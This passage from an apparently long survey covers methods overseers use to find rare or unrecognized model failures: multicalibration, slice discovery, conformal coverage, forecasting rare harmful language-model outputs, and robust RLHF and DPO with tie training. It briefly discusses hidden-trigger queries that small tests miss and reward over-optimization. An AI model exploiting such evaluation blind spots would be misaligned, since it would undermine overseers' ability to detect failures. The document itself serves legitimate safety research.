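The choice was right, though one good choice among four networks is modest evidence. The guarantee does not cover the later images, because they come from a different distribution. Even the best network got most of the African images wrong.

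The choice of Z limits what the method can find. If every ward has the same share of patients without a chest drain, and the model fails on them everywhere, it appears to do equally well in every ward and W_α is no higher than the average. Adding the full input and the label to Z covers every possible group, but W_α then becomes the ordinary CVaR, which is usually too high to be useful.

### Auditing millions of overlapping groups

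Another approach is to specify a class of rules, each of which picks out a group, and check them all. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, do this for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated on a group if, among members to whom it gives a probability of 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. It is multicalibrated over a class C if this holds for every group S in C. For every predicted value v,

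| v − E[p*(i) | i in S, x(i) = v] | ≤ ε,

where x(i) is the prediction for individual i, p*(i) is the true probability, and ε is the tolerance. (The full definition makes an exception for values of v that very few members receive.)

Their motivating example is a lender who assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying, which is low. These predictions are calibrated on the community as a whole but far too low for its creditworthy members. If some rule in C identifies those members, the predictions violate multicalibration, even if nobody had thought of those members as a group.

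The algorithm alternates between auditing and correcting:

1. For each group in C and each predicted value, compare the prediction with how often the event happened.
2. If they differ by more than the tolerance, move the predictions for those members to the observed rate.
3. Repeat until no group fails.

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of a disease for each of 1,000 patients, but 35% of the 200 smokers among them turn out to have it. The algorithm raises the prediction for those 200 to 35%, which lowers their average squared error by 0.15², or 0.0225. Every correction lowers the squared error by at least some minimum amount, and squared error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm eventually stops. Because the corrections lower squared error, they reduce accuracy little, if at all.

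The groups that the loop checks depend on its earlier corrections, so reusing the same data could lead it to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by adding noise to the comparisons, a technique from privacy research. The number of examples they need grows like

log|C| / (ε^5.5 · α^1.5),

where |C| is the number of groups and α the smallest group's share of the population. The number of groups hardly matters. Rules that combine four out of 100 yes-or-no attributes define about 63 million groups, but by this formula they take only 2.6 times as many examples as 1,000 groups. Group size and precision matter much more. Going from groups of 10% to groups of 1% takes 32 times as many examples, and halving the tolerance takes 45 times as many.

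Computing time is the other obstacle, because a direct audit has to check each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a faster audit is possible exactly when a problem called weak agnostic learning can be solved efficiently. In this problem, some rule in C predicts a set of labels somewhat better than chance, and the algorithm has to find a rule that also beats chance. For many rich classes, researchers believe that no efficient method exists. An overseer who wants to cover every group a neural network could recognize therefore has to rely on a search without guarantees, which may miss a failing group.

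The rules can use only the information in the input, so they cannot identify a group that differs only in something unrecorded. If a chest drain is visible on an X-ray, the class can include a rule that detects it, whether or not anyone has thought of drains. A multicalibrated model can also be wrong often. If a fair coin decides the outcome, a constant prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated. The overseer gets a model whose stated uncertainty is right for every group in the class, and a doctor can use that uncertainty to decide when to order another test.

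### Asking people to name what fails

Someone looking at a set of failures may recognize a group that nobody had listed, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. Slice discovery algorithms try to make this easier by grouping data into "slices", sets of similar cases on which the model does badly. They usually cluster the model's features or those of another network, taking the model's errors into account. *No Subclass Left Behind*, which found the skin lesions that had needed a biopsy, is an early example.

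Most tests of these algorithms measure how well the algorithms recover groups that researchers already know. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that the benchmarks mainly cover image classification and simplified spurious correlations, such as those in Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the algorithms find unrecognized groups. The tests also leave out the last step, in which a person has to work out what the cases in a slice have in common.

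Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They ran two leading algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen participants looked at a total of 40 slices, or sets of images, and wrote 180 hypotheses about where the network did badly. Some of the slices were random samples of the network's mistakes, included as a baseline. The researchers then collected up to 40 images that matched each hypothesis and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the object in general.

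Participants were more likely to form a correct hypothesis from the algorithms' slices than from random mistakes, so the tools help. However, the number of images in a slice that fit a participant's description was not significantly associated with whether the hypothesis was correct. Different participants often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

The lack of association matters because earlier researchers had treated coherent slices as a sign of success, and a coherent slice can mislead. If a network finds the stop sign in 950 of 1,000 snowy photographs, an algorithm can build a slice from 20 of the 50 failures. Every picture in the slice shows snow, so a person would conclude that the network can't handle snow, although it is 95% accurate on snowy photographs. Johnson and colleagues point out that a company could then waste money collecting more of them, or even make the network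 worse on other groups.

The remedy is to test the hypothesis on all cases that fit the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends using slice discovery to suggest hypotheses and a separate tool to collect the matching cases. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly argues that audits of language models have to separate choosing a group by looking at the results from validating it. Chance alone can produce slices with high error rates. Suppose a model has the same 10% error rate everywhere, and an algorithm searches 1,000 slices of 50 cases each. About three of them will have an error rate of 24% or more, and on fresh data all three will probably fall back towards 10%.

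Newer methods describe slices in words from the start. *CB-SLICE* (2026) trains a model to predict human-readable concepts, then uses those concepts to find failures. It distinguishes slices in which the model gets a concept wrong from slices in which the model recognizes every concept but the combination is rare. The paper reports that the method recovered known failures and found new ones, but that it may do worse when the concepts are noisy or incomplete. An overseer who uses it lists concepts instead of groups. A list of concepts is easier to write, because it can include "drain" before anyone suspects that drains matter, but it can still be incomplete.

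### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction has the model return a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, instead of a single answer. It does not identify the group on which the model fails. In the simplest version, an overseer runs the model on calibration data, which are labeled cases it did not train on, and finds the cutoff that the model's probability for the right answer meets or exceeds in 90% of cases. If the cutoff is 0.3, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image that gets 0.8 for "waterbird" and 0.2 for "landbird" receives one label, and an image that gets 0.6 and 0.4 receives both. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

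However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Ideally, the sets would contain the right answer 90% of the time for every possible input. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) cites earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can achieve this exactly from a finite sample while keeping the sets small enough to be informative. Most inputs never occur in the calibration data, so the data cannot rule out a different pattern of errors on those inputs.

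In one Waterbirds test, the prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group was 2.5% of the data, so the failures there lowered the overall figure by about one percentage point.

Octadion and colleagues compared two remedies. The first changed how the model was trained, using ERM or one of four methods designed to protect groups, including Group DRO and Automatic Feature Reweighting on the last layer. The second kept the model and gave each group its own threshold. They tested both with four pretrained networks on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. The table shows worst-group coverage on Waterbirds.

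| Pretrained network | ERM, one threshold | ERM, a threshold per group | Range across training methods, one threshold | Range across training methods, a threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% | 29.0 points | 0.8 points |
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% | 35.8 points | 2.4 points |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% | 21.7 points | 0.7 points |

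On the celebrity photographs, giving each group its own threshold raised coverage by 6 to 8 points and left almost no difference in coverage between training methods. As Octadion and colleagues acknowledge, a separate threshold sets each group's coverage directly, which makes this result less surprising. The main finding is how badly a single threshold can fail, and how much that failure depends on training.

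Coverage can also improve without any gain in accuracy, because the sets can include more labels. With the CLIP network, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. There are only two labels, so at least 28% of those sets contained both and gave the user no information. Robust training is still useful here because it tended to make the worst group's sets smaller, but the evidence was too weak to rank the training methods.

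The gains from separate thresholds depend on group labels. Every calibration image and every new image needs a background label, because the threshold for "waterbird" differs between land and water. Octadion and colleagues also tried predicting the background with a small classifier. With their main scoring rule, worst-group coverage stayed within 2 points of the result with true labels in 30 of 34 comparisons. But to build that classifier, someone had to label the backgrounds in the training data. The method therefore helps with an unlabeled group only if the overseer recognizes the group and can label a sample of it.

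Very rare groups also need a lot of calibration data. For 99% coverage, a group needs at least 99 calibration cases, because with fewer the rule has to include every label. If the group makes up one in 10,000 cases, collecting 99 of them takes about a million random cases.

### When the same prompt can succeed and fail

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Testing each question once cannot distinguish a model that always fails on the same 3% of questions from one that has a 3% chance of failing on any question, because both score 97%. If each question gets four independent tries and all four must be right, the first model still scores 97%, while the second scores 89%. Only the first model has a specific group of failing inputs that an overseer could look for.

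*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve at least one version of every task, so their failures reflected inconsistency more than inability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark.

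These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five test models had already got wrong. They also started from failures people had shared on social media. The benchmark shows how much a single-try score can miss, but it covers only kinds of failure that somebody had already noticed.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

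Repeated tries also provide information about failures that have not happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with some unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query with a probability of 0.1% can look safe in a test with one try. In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

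Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink as a power of n. They fit this relation to the ten highest probabilities in a test and extend it to larger n. Suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of 0.03% and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 1.8%, so −log Q is about 8 and 4. Each tenfold increase in n halves −log Q, so the forecast is e⁻², or 14%, for the top query in 10,000 and e⁻¹, or 37%, for the top query in 100,000.

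The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, with queries about 19 chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes tested, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

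Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

A forecast can go beyond the 3/n limit by assuming that the pattern among the riskiest test queries continues. This assumption is reasonable if risk rises gradually from one query to the next, but poor for a small group of queries that the model handles quite differently, such as those containing a hidden trigger. If the group makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them, and the other queries provide no evidence about it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The overseer has to name the behavior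 in advance, but not the inputs that cause it.

### Estimating what sampling never finds

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies events too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Wu and Hilton fed random strings of tokens to small language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs.

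One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the token more common, then corrects for the change. If the inputs that produce the token are 10,000 times as common in the new distribution and the token appears in 1% of draws, its true probability is 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. The other approach needs no example of an input that produces the token. It records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the method then counts how many would produce the token. The method treats the two parts as independent.

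Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it has the same weakness as adversarial search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate how often that code would occur if we treat the outputs as random. A method that works from activations could in principle estimate the risk of a failure even when no search can find an input that triggers it.

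Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches and with the way Wu and Hilton scored them. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero. Recombining activations tends to give estimates that are too high, because the two parts are not independent. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an overseer would not have.

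Their own method also works on activations, but reaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If half the activations pass each stage, 20 stages reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. The method relies on a fitted model of which activations are typical, so its estimates can be off if that model is wrong.

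The best estimator depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer it for that reason.

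Neither paper is close to estimating the failures that overseers fear most. Their inputs are random strings of tokens, and the event is a single token that a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton note that the worrying behaviors probably involve long outputs or a series of actions in the world, such as forming and carrying out a plan.

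## Do these methods work for language models trained on human feedback?

Many requests to a language model have no recorded right answer, so developers often train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have adapted several robust methods to this kind of training, with some success on groups they already knew about. But the loss measures disagreement with human raters, so when raters consistently make a mistake, a model that copies it may incur little loss, and the robust methods may give those examples no extra weight.

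### From comparisons to a trained model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer y a score r(y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

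σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the formula gives an 88% probability that the rater chooses A. The loss is then 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores, while a penalty with strength β limits how far it moves from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward for answer y and fits that reward directly to the comparisons. Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer.

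A group in such data can be any of these:

- A kind of user, such as people from one country or people who want short answers. Raters from different groups can disagree without anyone being mistaken.
- A kind of request, such as chemistry questions.
- A situation that raters tend to misjudge, such as a long program with a flaw that takes an hour to find.

Robust training methods apply fairly directly when the rare cases are particular kinds of users or requests. They are harder to apply to situations that raters misjudge, because the labels for those situations are wrong.

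### When every rater's group is known

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies Group DRO to DPO and a related method, using kinds of users or requests as the groups. The method also adds the group to the prompt, for example as a description of the user, so the model can answer different groups differently. Someone therefore has to supply the user's group whenever the model is used, which Group DRO for images does not require.

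They prove that the worst-group loss approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. Like the proof for Group DRO, theirs requires a convex loss, so it applies to training the last layer of a language model but not the whole model.

The main experiment used survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the preferred answer was the most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. With the language model Gemma-2B, the robust method achieved a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary version. The model had started out worse on two of the five countries, which were Egypt and Japan if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. In that case, a shortage of data would not explain Japan's poor result, because Japan had the most questions.

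This setup lists countries as groups, but not the people within each country who disagree with most of it. It cannot protect those people because their answers never appear as the preferred option.

Newer work still requires group labels. *TPO* (2026) also guards against changes in preferences and prompts within each group, but its formulas still refer to each group separately. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares each named group's welfare with the best it could have had, and relies on knowing who belongs to each group.

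### Inferring groups from disagreement

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that raters belong to hidden groups. If group u makes up a share η(u) of the raters and prefers A to B with probability p_u, then a rater drawn at random prefers A with probability Σ η(u) p_u. A single reward model learns this average.

Reinforcement learning can then make the model almost always give the answer most raters prefer, even when the reward model has correctly learned what proportion prefers each answer. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A and 10% prefer B. The fitted reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(2.2/0.1), or about 3.5 billion.

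Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model's parameters must differ from those that suit group u by at least

ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the features. The bound is higher for smaller groups, though it less than doubles between a group of 50% and a group of 1%.

Their remedy fits several reward models by expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating which model best explains which data and refitting the models accordingly. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among them, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

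In one test with movie reviews, a majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews without regard to length. The paper reports that its method did better than existing ones with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. This is a fair test of withheld labels, but the researchers had divided the preferences into two clear groups beforehand.

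Real disagreement can be harder to interpret. If 90% of the comparisons on some question favor A, a tenth of the raters may always prefer B, or every rater may pick B a tenth of the time. The pooled comparisons look the same either way. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person can distinguish these cases, just as side information about environments can help with images.

It is hard to tell from one comparison which group a rater belongs to. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of raters and chooses the shorter answer 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. A rater who picks the shorter answer once has a 31% chance of belonging to the minority. After five such choices in a row, the chance is 99%. A group whose preference shows up in only one or two comparisons per rater would be very hard to separate from noise.

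Maximizing the lowest reward also requires the reward models to share a scale, which comparisons do not provide. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model leaves all its predictions unchanged. But that group will then appear well served whatever the language model does, so training will not optimize for it. Developers can standardize the scores, but how they do so affects which group counts as worst off.

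*MPO* (2025) describes the method as expensive because it needs several reward models, and notes that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

### DRO-REBEL

An overseer who does not want to divide people into groups can use a general uncertainty set instead. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, propose a family of such methods called DRO-REBEL. It builds on REBEL, an earlier method that replaces reinforcement learning with a series of regressions. At each step, the current language model π_t writes two answers, a₁ and a₂, and training minimizes

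( (1/η) [log(π(a₁)/π_t(a₁)) − log(π(a₂)/π_t(a₂))] − [r(a₁) − r(a₂)] )²,

where η here sets the size of the step. If a₁ scores 1.5 points higher and η is 0.2, the target for the difference in square brackets is 0.3, so the odds of a₁ against a₂ should rise by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35.

DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst expected value of this squared error over all data distributions within some distance of the training distribution. The choice of distance measure determines the algorithm. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, it reweights the examples. With the chi-square divergence, it searches for a single threshold, much as the method of Hashimoto and colleagues does. With the Wasserstein distance, it adds a penalty based on the gradient.

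Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error in the estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as d/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. Halving this bound takes about twice as much data. Earlier proofs for robust versions of DPO gave a bound of √(d/n), which takes about four times as much data to halve. The result assumes rewards that are linear in known features, a correspondingly simple language model, and data that cover all the relevant directions. It does not limit how badly the model can serve any group of users.

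The experiments covered a task about emotions, a benchmark with several objectives, and a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on preference mixtures absent from training. These tests measure performance when known preferences change in importance, so they could not include a preference that nobody had thought to score.

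### Why regret can be less pessimistic

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, vary the rewards instead of the data. They are concerned with over-optimization, in which a language model's answers keep scoring higher on the reward model used for training but get worse by a more reliable standard.

For each prompt, their method considers every set of rewards that differs from the learned ones by at most δ in total. Ordinary DRO would maximize the lowest expected reward over this set. Their method instead minimizes the highest regret, which is the gap between the language model's expected reward and that of the best available policy under the same rewards. (A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to each answer.)

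In this example, answers A, B and C have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. The table compares three policies that never give answer C.

| Probability of A and B | Expected learned reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% and 25% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% and 50% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

DRO chooses the even split. The most harmful change lowers the reward for the most probable answer, so spreading the probability out limits the damage. But the even split gives up a lot if A is even better than expected. If A's true reward is 5, the even split gets 3.5, a regret of 1.5. Minimizing regret gives the 75% policy, which hedges against a mistake about A but still uses A's higher score. Using regret also removes the problem of scale, because adding a constant to every reward changes both sides of the comparison equally.

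Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all answers correctly, the regret method gets at least as much true reward as DRO. This result is narrow, because under that condition a policy that always gave the top-ranked answer would do at least as well as either method, so hedging is useful only when the ranking may be wrong.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and used a separate reward model to judge quality. The table shows each method's highest score from the separate reward model and its score from the training reward model at the same point. Both scores are gains over the original model.

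| Training method | Peak score, separate reward model | Score under training reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal Policy Optimization | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The first two are standard reinforcement-learning methods without robust objectives. DRO did worse than both, which supports the claim that it was too pessimistic. The full regret method also raises δ as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without its refinements, the regret method loses its advantage.

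Wang and colleagues used the separate reward model to set the initial δ and tune other settings, but not to update the language model. This resembles using group labels to select a model. To do the same, an overseer would need a better judge than the training reward model, at least for a sample of answers. The experiment did not measure results for groups of users or kinds of requests, so it is evidence only about average quality.

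### Mistakes that raters share

Suppose a language model writes programs, and on one kind of task 95% of raters prefer a confident answer with a hidden flaw to a correct but hesitant one. The best-fitting reward model gives this choice a 95% probability and has an average loss of 0.20. On another kind of task, raters split 60 to 40 over a matter of taste, and the lowest possible average loss is 0.67. Group DRO would concentrate on the second kind of task because its loss is higher, even though nothing is wrong there. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss, as regret methods for classification do, would not reveal the flawed programs either, because the reward model already predicts the raters as well as possible on both kinds of task.

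Training gives little weight to these rare cases. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, write out the DPO update, which weights each comparison by the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. Once the model gives the raters' choice a probability of 95%, a comparison in which they preferred a flawed program has a weight of only 0.05.

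The other 5% of raters noticed the flaw, and their comparisons have a loss of 3.0. CVaR DRO could give these comparisons extra weight, which would help here, but as with mislabeled images, loss alone cannot distinguish them from accidental clicks. If all the raters miss the flaw, there are no such comparisons to give extra weight.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a robust method for ranked lists of answers on both noisy and clean labels. With clean labels, a model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 62.6 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 61.1 for ordinary training on pairs, so robust training evidently need not reduce quality. But random noise usually leaves most labels correct, so tests with noisy labels do not show whether a method can handle a mistake that most labelers share.

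Minimizing regret helps only if the mistake is small enough. In the example with three answers, suppose the raters overrate A by 4 points, so that its true reward is −1. This error exceeds the allowed change of 2, and the 75% policy has a regret of 2.25, three times its supposed worst case.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues address a related problem. Raters may judge correctly, yet the model may still learn to rely on an irrelevant feature that tends to accompany good answers, such as length. Let μ_c be the average amount by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones in quality, and μ_s the same for length. Scale both differences so that their mean square is 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two. In the approximation that Moya and colleagues use, which assumes small reward gaps, DPO gives length a weight of

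(2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

This formula does not include the amount of data, so adding more comparisons of the same kind does not remove the weight. In their post about the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) conclude that training on such comparisons makes AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even when no preference in the data is wrong.

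That conclusion is too broad. The weight is zero when μ_s = ρμ_c, meaning that chosen answers are longer only as much as their quality predicts. In this approximation, this holds if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and judge by quality alone. The theorem therefore matters when length helps predict raters' choices beyond what quality explains. With limited data, a model can also fail to separate two features that nearly always occur together.

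The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features, and to label the winner at random. If the model's rewards for the two answers differ by 2, its average loss is (0.13 + 2.13)/2 = 1.13, compared with 0.69 if the rewards are equal. Because the answers are equally good, the model can close the gap only by relying less on the irrelevant features.

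Under further simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues calculate how much this helps. If ties make up 30% of the data, and the irrelevant features vary five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs (in mean square), the weight on those features falls to at most 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 5), or 32%, of its previous size.

A test of the method used a language model that chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and lobby size were irrelevant but correlated with quality in training.

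| Irrelevant details in the test | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Go along with quality, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| No longer go along with quality | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Go against quality | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The gain is large, and accuracy on the original kind of data does not fall. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of ties matters. They point out that a tie teaches the model nothing if it already gives both answers the same reward, and that some ties can even increase reliance on irrelevant features. They trained a model on ordinary comparisons, then selected the ties where its rewards for the two answers differed most. In a new version of the hotel task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy when the irrelevant details went against quality, compared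 with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a task where safe answers usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

Selecting by reward gap works better here than selecting by loss does on ordinary data, because any gap on a true tie is an error, while a high loss on an ordinary comparison may come from a careless rater.

The method depends on the ties being correct. If a rater judges a flawed but confident program equal to a correct but hesitant one, training on that pair teaches the model that the flaw does not matter as long as the program sounds confident. Moya and colleagues exclude this kind of error by assuming that changing an irrelevant feature would not change people's preferences. Better judges, or more time per judgment, could produce more accurate ties, but the method cannot correct a mistake that even those judges make.

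Random labels also don't remove any bias in the ordinary comparisons. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tries to cancel such a bias with pairs biased in the opposite direction, but this requires an assumption about style that tie training does not need.

### Known groups with their labels withheld

None of these experiments tested whether a method protects a group that the researchers had not recognized. *MaxMin-RLHF* comes closest, since its method has to infer the two groups, but the researchers knew what the groups wanted and measured that. In the hotel and emoji tasks, the researchers created the ties by changing features they already knew were irrelevant.

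Tie training could in principle cover features that nobody has listed. Moya and colleagues suggest making tie-like pairs from answers to different prompts, which would vary many features at once. In a convincing test, one team would plant an irrelevant feature in natural comparisons, and another would collect ties without knowing what it was. Moya, Matlia and colleagues say that extending their method to natural preference data remains an open problem. The models in these tests were also tiny by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to deployed systems.

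Withholding group labels is not enough to test a method on mistakes that raters share, because the preference labels are also wrong. Researchers could use tasks with checkable answers, such as programs with hidden tests, and see whether the method improves results where the raters agreed on the wrong program. An overseer can run a similar check by paying experts to review a random sample of comparisons, including those on which the raters and the reward model agree. If 1% of comparisons contain a shared mistake, experts who can recognize these mistakes would find about ten in a sample of 1,000.
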